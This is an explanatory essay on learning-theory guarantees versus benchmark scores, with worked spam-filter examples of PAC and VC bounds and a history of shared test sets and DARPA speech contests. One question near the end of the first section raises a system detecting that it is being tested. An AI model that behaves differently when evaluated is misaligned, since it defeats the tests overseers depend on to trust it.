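# From Learning-Theory Guarantees to Benchmarks: Evidence in Machine Learning and AI Safety

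## Two kinds of evidence about a learned system

Machine learning means building computer programs from examples. To make a conventional spam filter, a programmer writes the rules by hand, such as blocking any message with a certain phrase or allowing any message from a certain address. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces their sorting. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, one of the founding papers of the mathematical study of learning, Valiant (1984) defined a learned program as one produced by any means other than explicit programming.

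People usually rely on a program because someone understands why it works. With a learned program, nobody wrote the rule, and in a large system nobody can read it, so researchers rely on two other kinds of evidence. The first is a theorem, in which a mathematician derives a limit on how often the learned program will err from stated assumptions about the data and the learning method. The second is a score, which anyone can get by running the program on examples with known answers and counting the mistakes. Scores on shared tests came to dominate the field. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also came to rely on them, and some of its researchers now hope to bring guarantees back.

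### A spam filter trained on 10,000 messages

Suppose an office's staff have marked each of 12,000 saved messages as spam or legitimate. An engineer shuffles the messages, gives 10,000 to a learning algorithm and sets aside the other 2,000. The algorithm has a hypothesis class, the set of all filters it could output. This might be every filter that gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. Training searches this class for a filter that makes few mistakes on the 10,000 messages.

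Making few mistakes on those same 10,000 messages is very weak evidence that the filter works. A program could store them all with their labels, look up each incoming message, and let anything unfamiliar through. Its training error would be zero, but it would catch no new spam. The office cares about generalization, which is how well the filter does on messages that were not used to train it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical analysis of what test scores can support, separate two quantities here. For a filter f and n messages, the measured error is

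R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a message, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The true error is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

which is the expected loss on a fresh message X with label Y, from whatever process produces the office's mail. Anyone with the labelled messages can compute the first. Nobody can compute the second, since that would take an unlimited supply of mail. Theorems and test scores are both ways of getting from something known to R(f).

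The 2,000 messages in the locked drawer are a held-out test set. If the filter gets 60 of them wrong, its measured error is 3%. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating such a figure as an estimate of the true error. The test messages must be independent of the filter, so nobody may train on them. They must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution (the independent sampling assumption, usually written i.i.d. for "independent and identically distributed"). And there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, but they often require a larger test set.

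An ordinary inbox can violate all three. If one spammer sent the same advertisement 300 times, shuffling puts copies on both sides of the split, and even the lookup program appears to work until the campaign ends. If spammers change their wording next month, the office faces distribution shift, a difference between the mail in the test and the mail in use, and the 3% was measured on mail that no longer matches what the office receives. With 20 test messages instead of 2,000, one mistake would move the score by five percentage points.

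Dataset builders have sometimes had to rearrange their data to make the sampling assumption true. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the government data behind it, Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high-school students had written the test digits. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups and split them again. This made the assumption hold within the dataset but didn't ensure that it would hold for digits written by other people.

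### What a bound takes in and gives out

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far a model's true error can exceed its training error. A simple result in Valiant's paper illustrates the idea. An urn holds a very large number of marbles of S different types, in unknown proportions. Valiant proved that after 2h(S + ln h) random draws, with probability greater than 1 − 1/h, the types not yet drawn make up less than a fraction 1/h of the urn.

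The marble formula also applies to mail if every message the office receives follows one of 45 templates, and each template is always spam or always legitimate. With h = 100, the formula gives about 9,900 draws. So after 10,000 training messages, a lookup program that matches templates will, with more than 99% probability, err on less than 1% of future mail. The engineer can calculate this before any messages arrive, and doesn't need a test set to trust the result.

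The result has the form that researchers later named "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε and δ are both 0.01. The guarantee depends on the two assumptions about templates and on independent sampling. If the office's mail follows 45,000 templates instead of 45, the same formula gives a requirement of about nine million messages. If a spammer later invents a new template, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the office's mail.

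The engineer could measure the 3% score without assuming anything about templates or knowing how the filter works. This was a large part of the appeal of testing. Langley (1988) wrote in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, an editorial for the journal *Machine Learning*, that most learning algorithms are "too complex for formal analysis" and that experiment is the natural alternative where theory is lacking. Hardt and Recht similarly argue that researchers with a usable guarantee would hardly need held-out data.

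A bare score can still mislead. In Langley's example, the most common class covers 90% of cases, so a learner with 91% accuracy has achieved almost nothing. An office where nine messages in ten are legitimate could reach 90% with a filter that never blocks anything. A low score can also be a good result. If 30% of the labels are wrong, 69% accuracy is close to the best possible.

### Proof, worst cases and rankings

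Evidence about a learned system can be proved or measured, can concern the worst case or the average, and can evaluate the system on its own or rank it against others. These three distinctions are separate and can combine in different ways, but people often treat "theory" as proofs about the worst case and "benchmarks" as measured averages and rankings.

A proof can use a measurement such as a test score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages that Hardt and Recht apply to test sets, implies that if a filter is fixed before the test, its measured and true error differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of test messages. For 2,000 messages and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 3 percentage points, so the office can conclude with 95% confidence that the filter's true error is at most about 6%. Like the urn result, this bound depends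 on independent sampling. The only doubt about a theorem's conclusion is whether its assumptions hold, while a raw measurement is certain for the 2,000 tested messages but leaves doubt about every other message.

A worst-case claim covers even the least favourable member of some set, so it helps to ask what the set contains. An average-case claim can be true even though some cases go badly. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an image classifier, in 1957. A theorem proved soon afterwards limits the total number of mistakes it can make on any sequence of examples that a linear rule can separate, whatever their order. This limit doesn't depend on probability. Valiant's guarantee combines both kinds of claim. It holds for every distribution of examples, but it limits only the average error under that distribution. In the urn version, the permitted 1% of errors could consist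 of every message from one client.

Measurement can also target the worst case. A tester who spends a week writing messages to slip past the filter can find failures that are missed by averaging over 2,000 ordinary messages. Accuracy figures for separate groups can mislead too. Hardt and Recht describe a standard model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. It is about 85% accurate overall, 91% on Black people and nearly 93% on women. As with Langley's 90% problem, accuracy is higher for these groups because almost everyone in them falls below the cutoff in this old dataset, so guessing "below" is nearly always right.

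The last distinction is between a claim about one model and a ranking of many. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and metric on which researchers compare models, and a leaderboard is the public ranking that results. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, largely matches their order on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers then built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size, retrained the main model designs on it from scratch, and found the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

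This is useful to an engineer choosing between two learning methods. It is much less useful to the office that wants to know whether the better filter is good enough to switch on, because the top-ranked filter can still be unfit for use.

### What assurance asks for

The office wants something stronger, which engineers who build security-critical systems call assurance. In its glossary entry for *security assurance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a definition adapted from an international engineering standard: "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim about a system has been or will be achieved. Its entry for *assurance case* describes a reasoned, auditable document that sets out the argument, evidence and explicit assumptions behind such a claim. Applied to AI safety, assurance is justified confidence, open to outside checking, that a system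 will not cause specified harms.

Avoiding "specified harms" requires more than good average performance. Suppose one message in a thousand is a fake password reset that would let a thief into the office's accounts. The test set contains about two of these, and missing every one adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the filter's error rate. The loss ℓ also assigns a loss of 1 both to letting an advertisement through and to throwing away a court summons, though the office would not consider these mistakes equally serious.

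Another definition that NIST lists requires sufficient resistance to intentional penetration or bypass. Spammers try to bypass a filter by sending variations until something gets through, so the mail changes in response to the filter. The independent sampling assumption excludes this behaviour, so neither the 3% score nor the urn theorem covers it.

Outside checking matters for both kinds of evidence. An auditor would ask where the 2,000 messages came from, who kept them, and whether anyone adjusted the filter after seeing the results. The auditor should also ask who counted the 45 templates, because a correct proof based on an unexamined assumption gives the office no more reason for confidence than a score from an unsupervised test.

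### Theory did not come first

Machine learning has used both theorems and tests since its early years, rather than starting with theorems and turning to tests later. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers. Highleyman mailed the punch cards to Woody Bledsoe, who trained a recognition method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first use of a train-test split. The perceptron theorems date from the same period. In his 1961 dissertation, Highleyman formally studied such splits and also proposed, on the theoretical side, choosing the rule with the lowest error on the available data, which is now known as empirical risk minimization.

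Leading researchers in mainstream AI turned to symbols and hand-written logical rules rather than to methods with statistical guarantees. According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability.

When learning from data returned to prominence, theorems and tests appeared at almost the same time. Valiant's paper was published in November 1984. In 1987, the PhD student David Aha set up the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public file archive of datasets on which researchers could compare their algorithms. The speech-recognition tests of DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in March 1987, according to Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. Langley's 1988 editorial in favour of experiment opened by acknowledging recent progress in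 theory.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use interviews, archives and publication data to trace how the kind of evidence that carried authority changed afterwards. They find that, over time, a state-of-the-art benchmark result replaced theoretical novelty as the requirement for acceptance at the major venues, though it was not always sufficient. Theorists continued to prove theorems even though the field no longer required them.

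Whether that was a good trade depends on several open questions. What did the classical bounds guarantee, and why were they so uninformative about the deep neural networks that performed best on benchmarks? Statisticians advised researchers to keep test data locked away, but researchers published it online. Why did the benchmark rankings remain reliable anyway, and when do they stop being reliable? Safety researchers now argue largely from tests, so how much can a test that finds no problem establish when the harm is rare, or when the system can detect that it is being tested? Could newer statistical bounds, machine-checked proofs or theorems about training methods provide assurance for such systems, or would they only replace the current doubts with doubts about assumptions that nobody knows how to check?

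## How a PAC bound works and what it promises

The urn theorem bounds the error of a program that memorizes templates. Valiant used it as a step towards showing that a machine can learn general rules with a feasible amount of data and time.

### Limited data and limited time

Valiant calls a class of programs learnable if one algorithm can find a good approximation to any program in the class. The algorithm receives random examples, which may come from any distribution. In some versions it can also ask an oracle, such as a human expert, whether a particular case fits the concept. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, it must output a program whose error is at most 1/h. Its running time must be polynomial in h, the number of variables and the size of the target program, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of each. Reading examples takes time, so this also limits how many the algorithm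 can use. Valiant used h for both error and confidence to keep the results simple, but later writers use separate parameters, ε and δ.

Suppose the office with the spam problem lists 20 suspicious words. A filter is any selection from the list, and it blocks a message that contains at least one selected word. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, such filters, and suppose one of them sorts the office's mail perfectly. An algorithm could try them all until it found one that fits the training messages, but each extra word doubles the number of filters, and 60 words give more than a billion billion. A faster algorithm starts with every word selected and removes any word that appears in a legitimate training message. After one pass through the training messages, the remaining filter sorts them all correctly. Valiant proved three classes of logical expressions learnable, and his algorithm for one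 of them eliminates candidates similarly.

Valiant expected the time limit to rule out a great deal. A cipher with a fixed key is easy to compute, but if the cipher is good, an attacker can't predict its output even after seeing the output for many chosen inputs. An algorithm that could learn every easily computed function would break the cipher, so if good ciphers exist, some easily computed functions are not learnable. The obstacle is computing time, not a lack of data. A 128-bit key allows 2¹²⁸ possible rules for the first bit of the output, and by the formula derived below, about 1,870 random examples are enough to single out a rule with at most 5% error, but nobody can find that rule in a reasonable time. Valiant concluded that if the learnable classes were as limited as they appeared, a teacher would have to break a complicated concept into simple ones and put them in order, much as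 a programmer does.

### Why a bad filter rarely survives

The amount of data needed follows from a calculation. A filter is bad if its true error is more than ε. A bad filter sorts one random message correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it sorts n messages correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. We can multiply the probabilities because we assume the messages are sampled independently. For ε = 0.05 and n = 100, this bound is about 0.6%.

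That would be reassuring if the office had chosen its filter before looking at the mail. But training selects a filter because it fits the mail, and among a million candidates some bad ones may fit by luck. The calculation therefore has to cover all of them. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. If |H| is the number of filters in the hypothesis class, the probability that any bad filter survives is at most

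|H|(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ |H|e^(−εn)

This is no more than δ when

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For the 20-word filters, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, so 370 messages are enough. With at least 99% probability, every filter that makes no mistakes on those messages has a true error of at most 5%, so the guarantee holds whichever one the algorithm picks. With only 100 messages, the bound on the probability of failure is about 6,000, which is vacuous (true but useless) because no probability exceeds 1. Adding a word to the list doubles the number of filters but raises the requirement by only about 14 messages, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of the number of filters.

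The 99% describes the procedure. If many offices with similar mail each drew 370 messages, a bad filter would survive in at most about one office in a hundred. But an office that has seen its own results can't necessarily be 99% sure of its own filter. The statistician Radford Neal pointed out that people often misread bounds this way. In *The State of Tight Bounds*, a blog post from the mid-2000s, Langford agreed that this is a fallacy and that it also affects bounds from test sets.

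### When no filter is perfect

In real mail, some spam contains none of the 20 words, and some legitimate messages contain one. If no filter in the class is perfect, the algorithm can't reject a filter for a single mistake and has to look for the one with the lowest measured error. The office then needs every filter's measured error to be close to its true error, a property theorists call uniform convergence.

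Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margin of error for the 2,000 test messages, says that the measured and true error of one fixed filter differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Adding this up over the class and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

With the same ε and δ, the office now needs 3,833 messages, ten times as many. If the chosen filter gets 8% of them wrong, the office can conclude that its true error is at most 13%, using a method that fails for at most one in a hundred samples. The filter with the lowest measured error is also at most 10 percentage points worse than the best in the class, because each filter's measured error could be off by up to 5 points.

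The second setting requires more data because the algorithm must estimate filters' error rates instead of just ruling filters out. In the first setting, one mistake was enough to reject a filter, and a filter with 5% error makes a mistake about once in 20 messages. In the second, the algorithm may have to distinguish a filter that is wrong 30% of the time from one that is wrong 35% of the time. Both make many mistakes, so it takes many messages to tell them apart. Random fluctuation in a measured error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving ε quadruples the data requirement, whereas in the first setting it only doubled it.

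Testing one fixed filter on held-out messages to the same precision takes 1,060 messages. The other 2,800 or so are needed because the same data is used both to choose among a million filters and to measure the chosen one.

### Classes with infinitely many members

Many useful classes are infinite. A filter that gives each word a weight can use any number as a weight, so ln|H| is infinite and the formulas above give no finite bound. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had avoided this problem in 1971, thirteen years before Valiant's paper, by counting the ways a class can label a finite set of points.

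A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) brought this idea into Valiant's framework and illustrated it with intervals on a line, where each interval labels the points inside it yes and all others no. Intervals shatter the points 1 and 2, because some interval covers both, another covers neither, and others cover either one alone. They cannot shatter any set of three points, because an interval that covers the outer two must also cover the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many of them.

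A small VC dimension helps because the class can then label a large sample in relatively few ways. Intervals can label 100 points in only 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways. For any class with VC dimension d, the number of ways to label n points eventually grows no faster than nᵈ. The logarithm of this number replaces the ln|H| used in the bound for finite classes.

Blumer and colleagues proved that, leaving computing time aside, a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. When some member of the class is perfect, any algorithm that fits the training data succeeds with

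n ≥ max[(4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)]

An infinite VC dimension means that, for any number n, the class can fit every possible labelling of some set of n points. Convex polygons are an example, because a polygon can pick out any subset of points arranged on a circle. A perfect fit to such points is therefore no evidence about other points. Learning is still possible if the amount of data is allowed to depend on how many edges the true polygon has.

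The bound can require far more data than is available. A filter that weights 1,000 words draws a flat boundary in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and such boundaries have VC dimension 1,001. For 5% error and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 1.3 million messages, even if a perfect filter exists, but the office has only 10,000.

Part of this comes from the formula's generality. Blumer and colleagues considered learning what counts as a "medium build" from people's heights and weights, where the true rule is a rectangle on a chart of height against weight. Their algorithm draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, and a direct proof shows that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough, or 480 for the usual ε and δ. For rectangles, which have VC dimension 4, the general formula gives more than 5,100 examples.

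### Margins and the support vector machine

*Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) describes a way to separate classes with curved, polynomial boundaries by computing extra features from the inputs and drawing a flat boundary in the larger space. With 200 inputs and a polynomial of degree 4 or 5, that space can have a billion dimensions. If the data requirement always grew with the number of dimensions, such flexible classifiers would look impractical.

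Their method, now known as the support vector machine, chooses the boundary with the widest margin, the gap between the two classes of training examples. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0 and the labels yᵢ are +1 and −1, the algorithm minimizes ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example. The margin is then 2/‖w‖ wide. The theoretical reason to prefer a wide margin is that boundaries with a limited ‖w‖ can have a VC dimension below the number of dimensions. For data that no boundary separates cleanly, Cortes and Vapnik introduced a "soft margin", which lets some examples fall on the wrong side but penalizes them. An adjustable constant sets the weight of this penalty relative to the width of the margin.

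The bound limits the true error to the training error plus a term that grows with the VC dimension. A more flexible hypothesis class usually lowers the training error but raises the second term. Vapnik's principle of structural risk minimization is to choose the class with the smallest sum of the two.

A second bound uses the number of support vectors, the training examples at the edge of the margin, instead of the number of dimensions. The boundary depends only on these examples. If an engineer removes any other example and retrains, the boundary stays where it was and still classifies the removed example correctly, so only support vectors can be misclassified when left out. For data a boundary can separate, the expected error is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples.

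Cortes and Vapnik tried this on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, training one classifier per digit on 7,300 images and testing on 2,000. Going from polynomials of degree 3 to degree 7 increased the number of dimensions from about a million to about 10¹⁶. The average number of support vectors rose only from 148 to 190, and the combined system's test error went from 4.4% to 4.3%. For single classifiers, the support-vector bound was at most 3%, and the test error was at most 1.5%.

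The bound was within about a factor of two of the measured error, a striking result for a real problem. But it was not quite a guarantee, because the theorem concerns the average number of support vectors over many possible training sets, and Cortes and Vapnik substituted the number they observed in one.

### What the promise leaves out

Even a tight bound covers only one source of data and one measure of error. The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided the distribution does not change. In the discussion of Langford's post, a practitioner described a prostate cancer detector validated only on men in the United States. A bound for that detector would not cover patients elsewhere. Several samples from the same patient would also violate the assumption that samples are independent. Langford accepted that such problems sharply limit the theory's scope.

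The bound also does not cover spammers who probe the filter. Once they find one message that gets through, they can send it ten thousand times, and a filter with 5% true error will let every copy through.

A bound on a single error rate also counts a lost court summons and a missed advertisement equally. Valiant's original definition did distinguish between kinds of mistake, allowing the learned program to miss some positive cases but never to accept a negative one. An engineer can restore a distinction by assigning larger losses to worse mistakes, though only for harms that someone thought to include. The guarantee then requires more data. If losses range from 0 to M instead of 0 to 1, the data requirement from Hoeffding's inequality grows by a factor of M². If losing the summons counts as 100 times worse, the office would need about 38 million messages instead of 3,833 to estimate the average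 loss to within the same ε.

### The charge of pessimism

Critics at the time complained mostly that the bounds were too loose, even when all their assumptions held. Buntine, in *A Critique of the Valiant Model* (1989), imagined a steel plant that decides which products to anneal from six yes-or-no attributes. There are 64 possible products, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible rules. After 200 examples, the finite-class bound limits the error to 23% with 90% confidence. But 200 examples will usually include most of the 64 products and show the right answer for each of those. If only four are missing, the error should be around 4/64, or 6%.

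Buntine objected that the bound depends on the size of the sample but not on its contents. He also objected to planning for the worst rule that fits the data. If at most three apples in a carton of 200 are bad, a random pick is good at least 98.5% of the time, but a worst-case analysis can't guarantee a good apple. His third objection was that the bound makes no use of a designer's reasons for preferring some rules, such as simpler ones. He proposed a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a probability assigned to each possibility before seeing the data). In 24 simulated samples, his error estimate was usually just above the true maximum error and much closer to it than the bound was, though it was occasionally too low.

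In *Average Case Analysis of a k-CNF Learning Algorithm*, Hirschberg and Pazzani (1991) ran Valiant's elimination algorithm on 100 random sequences of examples of a known logical rule and compared its average error with the PAC bound. The bound always held, but it was well above the observed error. Their own average-case model predicted the error accurately, but they had to give it the correct rule and the probability of every feature, which is enough information to generate the data artificially. They also defended the PAC model, because its purpose is to bound the number of examples needed, not to predict average error.

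In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) traced the complaint to three worst-case assumptions behind VC bounds: the hardest rule in the class, the hardest distribution of examples, and an algorithm that always picks the worst rule consistent with the data. They relaxed all three and derived results for average performance. These results depend on a prior over the possible rules, and those for the average case also assume that the true rule is drawn from that prior.

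The critics were right that the bounds were poor forecasts. But each improvement relied on extra knowledge of the problem, and without it a user would be replacing a loose guarantee with a more precise estimate that could be wrong. Buntine himself granted that the bounds were valuable as upper limits. Planning a real system was also difficult because theorists knew how data requirements grew but seldom knew the exact numbers. *The Exact Sample Complexity of PAC-learning Problems*, a report from Aston University, described this as a major obstacle to using the VC dimension in practice. It found the minimum number of examples for problems with VC dimension 1, but its method did not carry over directly to higher dimensions.

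### Bounds for design, tests for deployment

Researchers in the 1990s used bounds mainly to design and justify algorithms, and the available evidence suggests they judged working systems by testing them. *Extending the Valiant Learning Model* (Amsterdam, 1988) observed that people rarely used Valiant's model in practice, partly because the classes known to be learnable were too restricted.

The support vector machine was the theory's great practical success. Bounds gave Cortes and Vapnik a reason to maximize the margin, but to show that the resulting classifier was good, they entered it in a benchmark study with 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, where it had a 1.1% error rate. The study's organizers were impressed that it matched specialized neural networks without any built-in knowledge of images, and noted that it would do just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled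 in the same way.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a neural-network system for reading bank checks. The bank considered automation worthwhile if a machine could read half the checks with less than 1% error and pass the rest to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business checks, the new system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly at the same error rate. The new system also beat other commercial readers in an independent test by systems integrators in 1995. Banks began using it in June 1996, and it later read millions of checks a day. Communications of the ACM reports successful field trials before the technology went into commercial machines.

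LeCun and colleagues cited Vapnik's work and used it to explain why a more flexible model needs more data. But they wrote that one estimates a system's error in the field by measuring it on separate test data, and they gave no generalization bound for the check reader. They probably knew about such bounds, since they worked at AT&T, as Cortes and Vapnik did.

The test didn't give the bank a strict statistical guarantee either. An error rate of 1% on 646 checks means about six mistakes. Even if those checks were a random sample of future ones, a standard 95% confidence interval would extend to about 2%, twice the bank's limit. The bank also had evidence from the independent test and the field trials, and it could keep checking the machine's output once the machine was in use.

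In the mid-2000s, Langford described this split as the state of the art. He wrote that bounds computed from training data helped with understanding learning and designing algorithms, but were "not very effective" for judging whether a predictor is good enough, for which he recommended held-out data. Some theorists were still trying to make such bounds useful for judging predictors. Langford's thesis, *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, computed bounds for decision trees and neural networks on real problems, and gave a method for combining evidence from training data and a held-out test.

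## How shared test sets became the field's method

Langford's advice to judge predictors on held-out data leaves open who should hold that data. A company that tests its own check reader chooses the checks, decides what counts as a mistake, and can withhold a bad result. If a rival does the same with different checks, nobody can compare the two error rates. In the late 1980s, American speech researchers began working under rules that took these choices away from system builders. This became known as the common task method.

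### The rules of a common task

A sponsor, often a government agency, picks a task, such as transcribing sentences read aloud. It gives every team the same recordings and transcripts for training, withholds other recordings for the test, and announces how it will score the results. On the test date, each team runs its system on the withheld recordings, and a referee scores all the output with the same program. The sponsor also requires the teams to explain to one another how their systems work.

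The usual score for speech is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's output with the correct transcript and counts the words that the system replaced (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I). With N words in the transcript,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

One sentence in TIMIT, an early speech dataset, is "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." A recognizer that outputs "she had a dark suit in greasy wash water year" has replaced one word and dropped another. Its error rate is 2/11, or 18%, which can be calculated without judging whether the mistakes were understandable.

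When every team uses the same data and a metric fixed in advance, no team can improve its score by choosing easier recordings or picking the measure that makes its system look best. Withholding the test recordings prevents a system from scoring well by memorizing answers. Requiring teams to share their methods matters mostly for the next round, when the losing teams can start from the winner's ideas.

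### What a fresh test set guarantees

A withheld test set also comes with a theorem. Suppose a team fixes its system before seeing any test cases, and the sponsor draws n cases independently from the same source as future cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score is then within ε of the true error, where ε is the Hoeffding margin used earlier for the spam filter:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the system gets 8% of the test cases wrong, the sponsor can report that its true error is between 6.6% and 9.4%, using a method whose range misses the true error at most one time in twenty.

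Unlike a PAC bound, the formula does not include the size of the hypothesis class. The candidate is chosen before the test data arrives, so the theorem has to cover only that one, whether it has ten adjustable numbers or a billion. The margin of error must be wider when someone picks the best of many entrants by test score or adjusts a system after seeing its score.

An engineer can use a PAC bound to work out before training how much data will be enough. A test-set guarantee is available only after training, and it may be precise and still show that the system performs badly. High precision also requires many test cases, about 1.8 million to narrow the margin of error from 1.4 percentage points to 0.1.

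Both guarantees assume that test examples are sampled independently, a condition real test sets often don't fully meet. TIMIT contains 6,300 recordings, ten from each of 630 speakers. Suppose a referee tests a recognizer on 1,000 of these recordings, from 100 people, and counts how many sentences it gets wrong. Treating the recordings as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But a recognizer that struggles with someone's voice may fail on all ten of that person's sentences. It is safer to treat each speaker as one draw, which raises the margin to almost 14 points.

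The choice of speakers matters too. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on how machine learning uses data, most TIMIT speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and about 92% were white. The creators recorded a few people with foreign accents but left those recordings off the published disc, so even a perfect score on TIMIT would not guarantee that a system works for people with such accents.

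### Mailed punch cards

Laboratories evaluated their character-recognition methods on their own data until the 1960s, when Highleyman mailed his handwritten characters to other laboratories. The characters served as a common test, without a sponsor or referee. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of competitive testing, reports that Highleyman and Kamentsky tried other people's methods on these characters. A method by Bledsoe and Browning, which had scored 78.4% in its creators' own tests, scored 19.6% on the shared characters.

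The drop showed that results on one laboratory's data were a poor guide to results on another's. The first figure could still have been right, since different handwriting or too few training examples could have caused much of the drop. Highleyman called the dataset an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and thought a formal standard would need much more careful design.

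Benchmarks then fell out of use for most of the 1970s, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They returned through speech recognition, which had lost much of its American funding after one man attacked the field.

### Pierce's attack and IBM's answer

John Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Labs who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 he chaired a committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he criticized speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's obituary of a leading speech researcher, quotes the letter at length. Pierce compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, called its work "an experience, not an experiment," and accused its researchers of building elaborate systems that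 failed in obscure ways and taught nobody anything.

Pierce criticized the field's methods because researchers did not build on one another's results. He also thought a machine could transcribe general speech only if it knew English about as well as a native speaker, so engineers should wait until scientists understood language better. Most American companies and universities retreated to small problems, such as recognizing isolated words from one speaker, or left the field.

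Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, answered the first complaint and ignored the second. His group treated transcription as a problem of probability. Given a sound A, their system looked for the word sequence W that maximizes

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and engineers can estimate it from transcribed recordings. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which they can estimate by counting word sequences in a large body of text. "A pair of shoes" and "a pear of shoes" sound the same, so the first factor is the same for both, but the second is higher for "a pair of shoes" because that phrase is far more common in writing.

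Many linguists and AI researchers thought this was the wrong way to study language. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not. Presumably neither had ever occurred, so he concluded that a statistical model would reject both equally. This is true of a model that gives every unseen sentence zero probability. Better models estimate the probability of new sentences from patterns in old ones, and Liberman notes that later work refuted Chomsky's claim as a general objection. In the late 1970s, though, an MIT student writing a speech-recognition thesis could still quote a professor's rule: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

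Jelinek's group settled disagreements about algorithms by experiment. They ran rival algorithms on the same training and test data and compared scores calculated by a program. A poor result could then count against an idea even if its inventor had a plausible explanation of why it should work.

### DARPA's competitions

DARPA turned this practice into a contest between laboratories. Charles Wayne started a new speech program there in 1986, and from 1987 he and another program manager, Allen Sears, oversaw regular tests. NIST prepared the data and refereed the tests. The original purpose was defensive; according to the abstract of a conference talk (AAAS, 2011), the common tasks began in "an attempt to ensure against fraud". Church (2017) wrote in *Emerging trends* that after Pierce's criticisms no other kind of program could have won funding, at least in America.

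Researchers complained that the constant testing was like going back to first grade. But teams that had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour on data they had set aside, and some laboratories without DARPA money joined in. Systems built on statistical models outscored those built on experts' hand-written rules about speech, and most teams switched to statistics. The contest allowed any method, so they could switch without first settling the theoretical argument about language.

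In Liberman's account, speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for many uses through many small improvements to the algorithms over several decades, without any single breakthrough. This contradicts Pierce's view that the science had to come first. Liberman's account is weaker evidence that the contests caused the progress, because much else changed in the same years. Interactive AI Magazine, introducing a history that Wayne co-wrote, also credits steady multiyear funding, larger collections of language data and rapidly increasing computing power. No comparable speech program ran without common tasks over the same period, so nobody can separate these causes cleanly.

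DARPA's program also produced datasets that anyone could use. A prototype of TIMIT came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into training and test sets. In 1992 DARPA and NIST extended the format to document search with the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual workshop built around shared tasks.

### Shared data without a referee

The UCI repository brought shared data to the rest of machine learning, but without most of DARPA's rules. No sponsor set a task, and no outside evaluator checked results. The files included all the correct answers, so researchers split the data into training and test sets and scored their systems themselves.

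Researchers adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. It also addressed a concern about contrived data. Rosenblatt had tested the perceptron on artificial variants of the letters E and X, and researchers who make up their own examples can favor their algorithm, even unintentionally.

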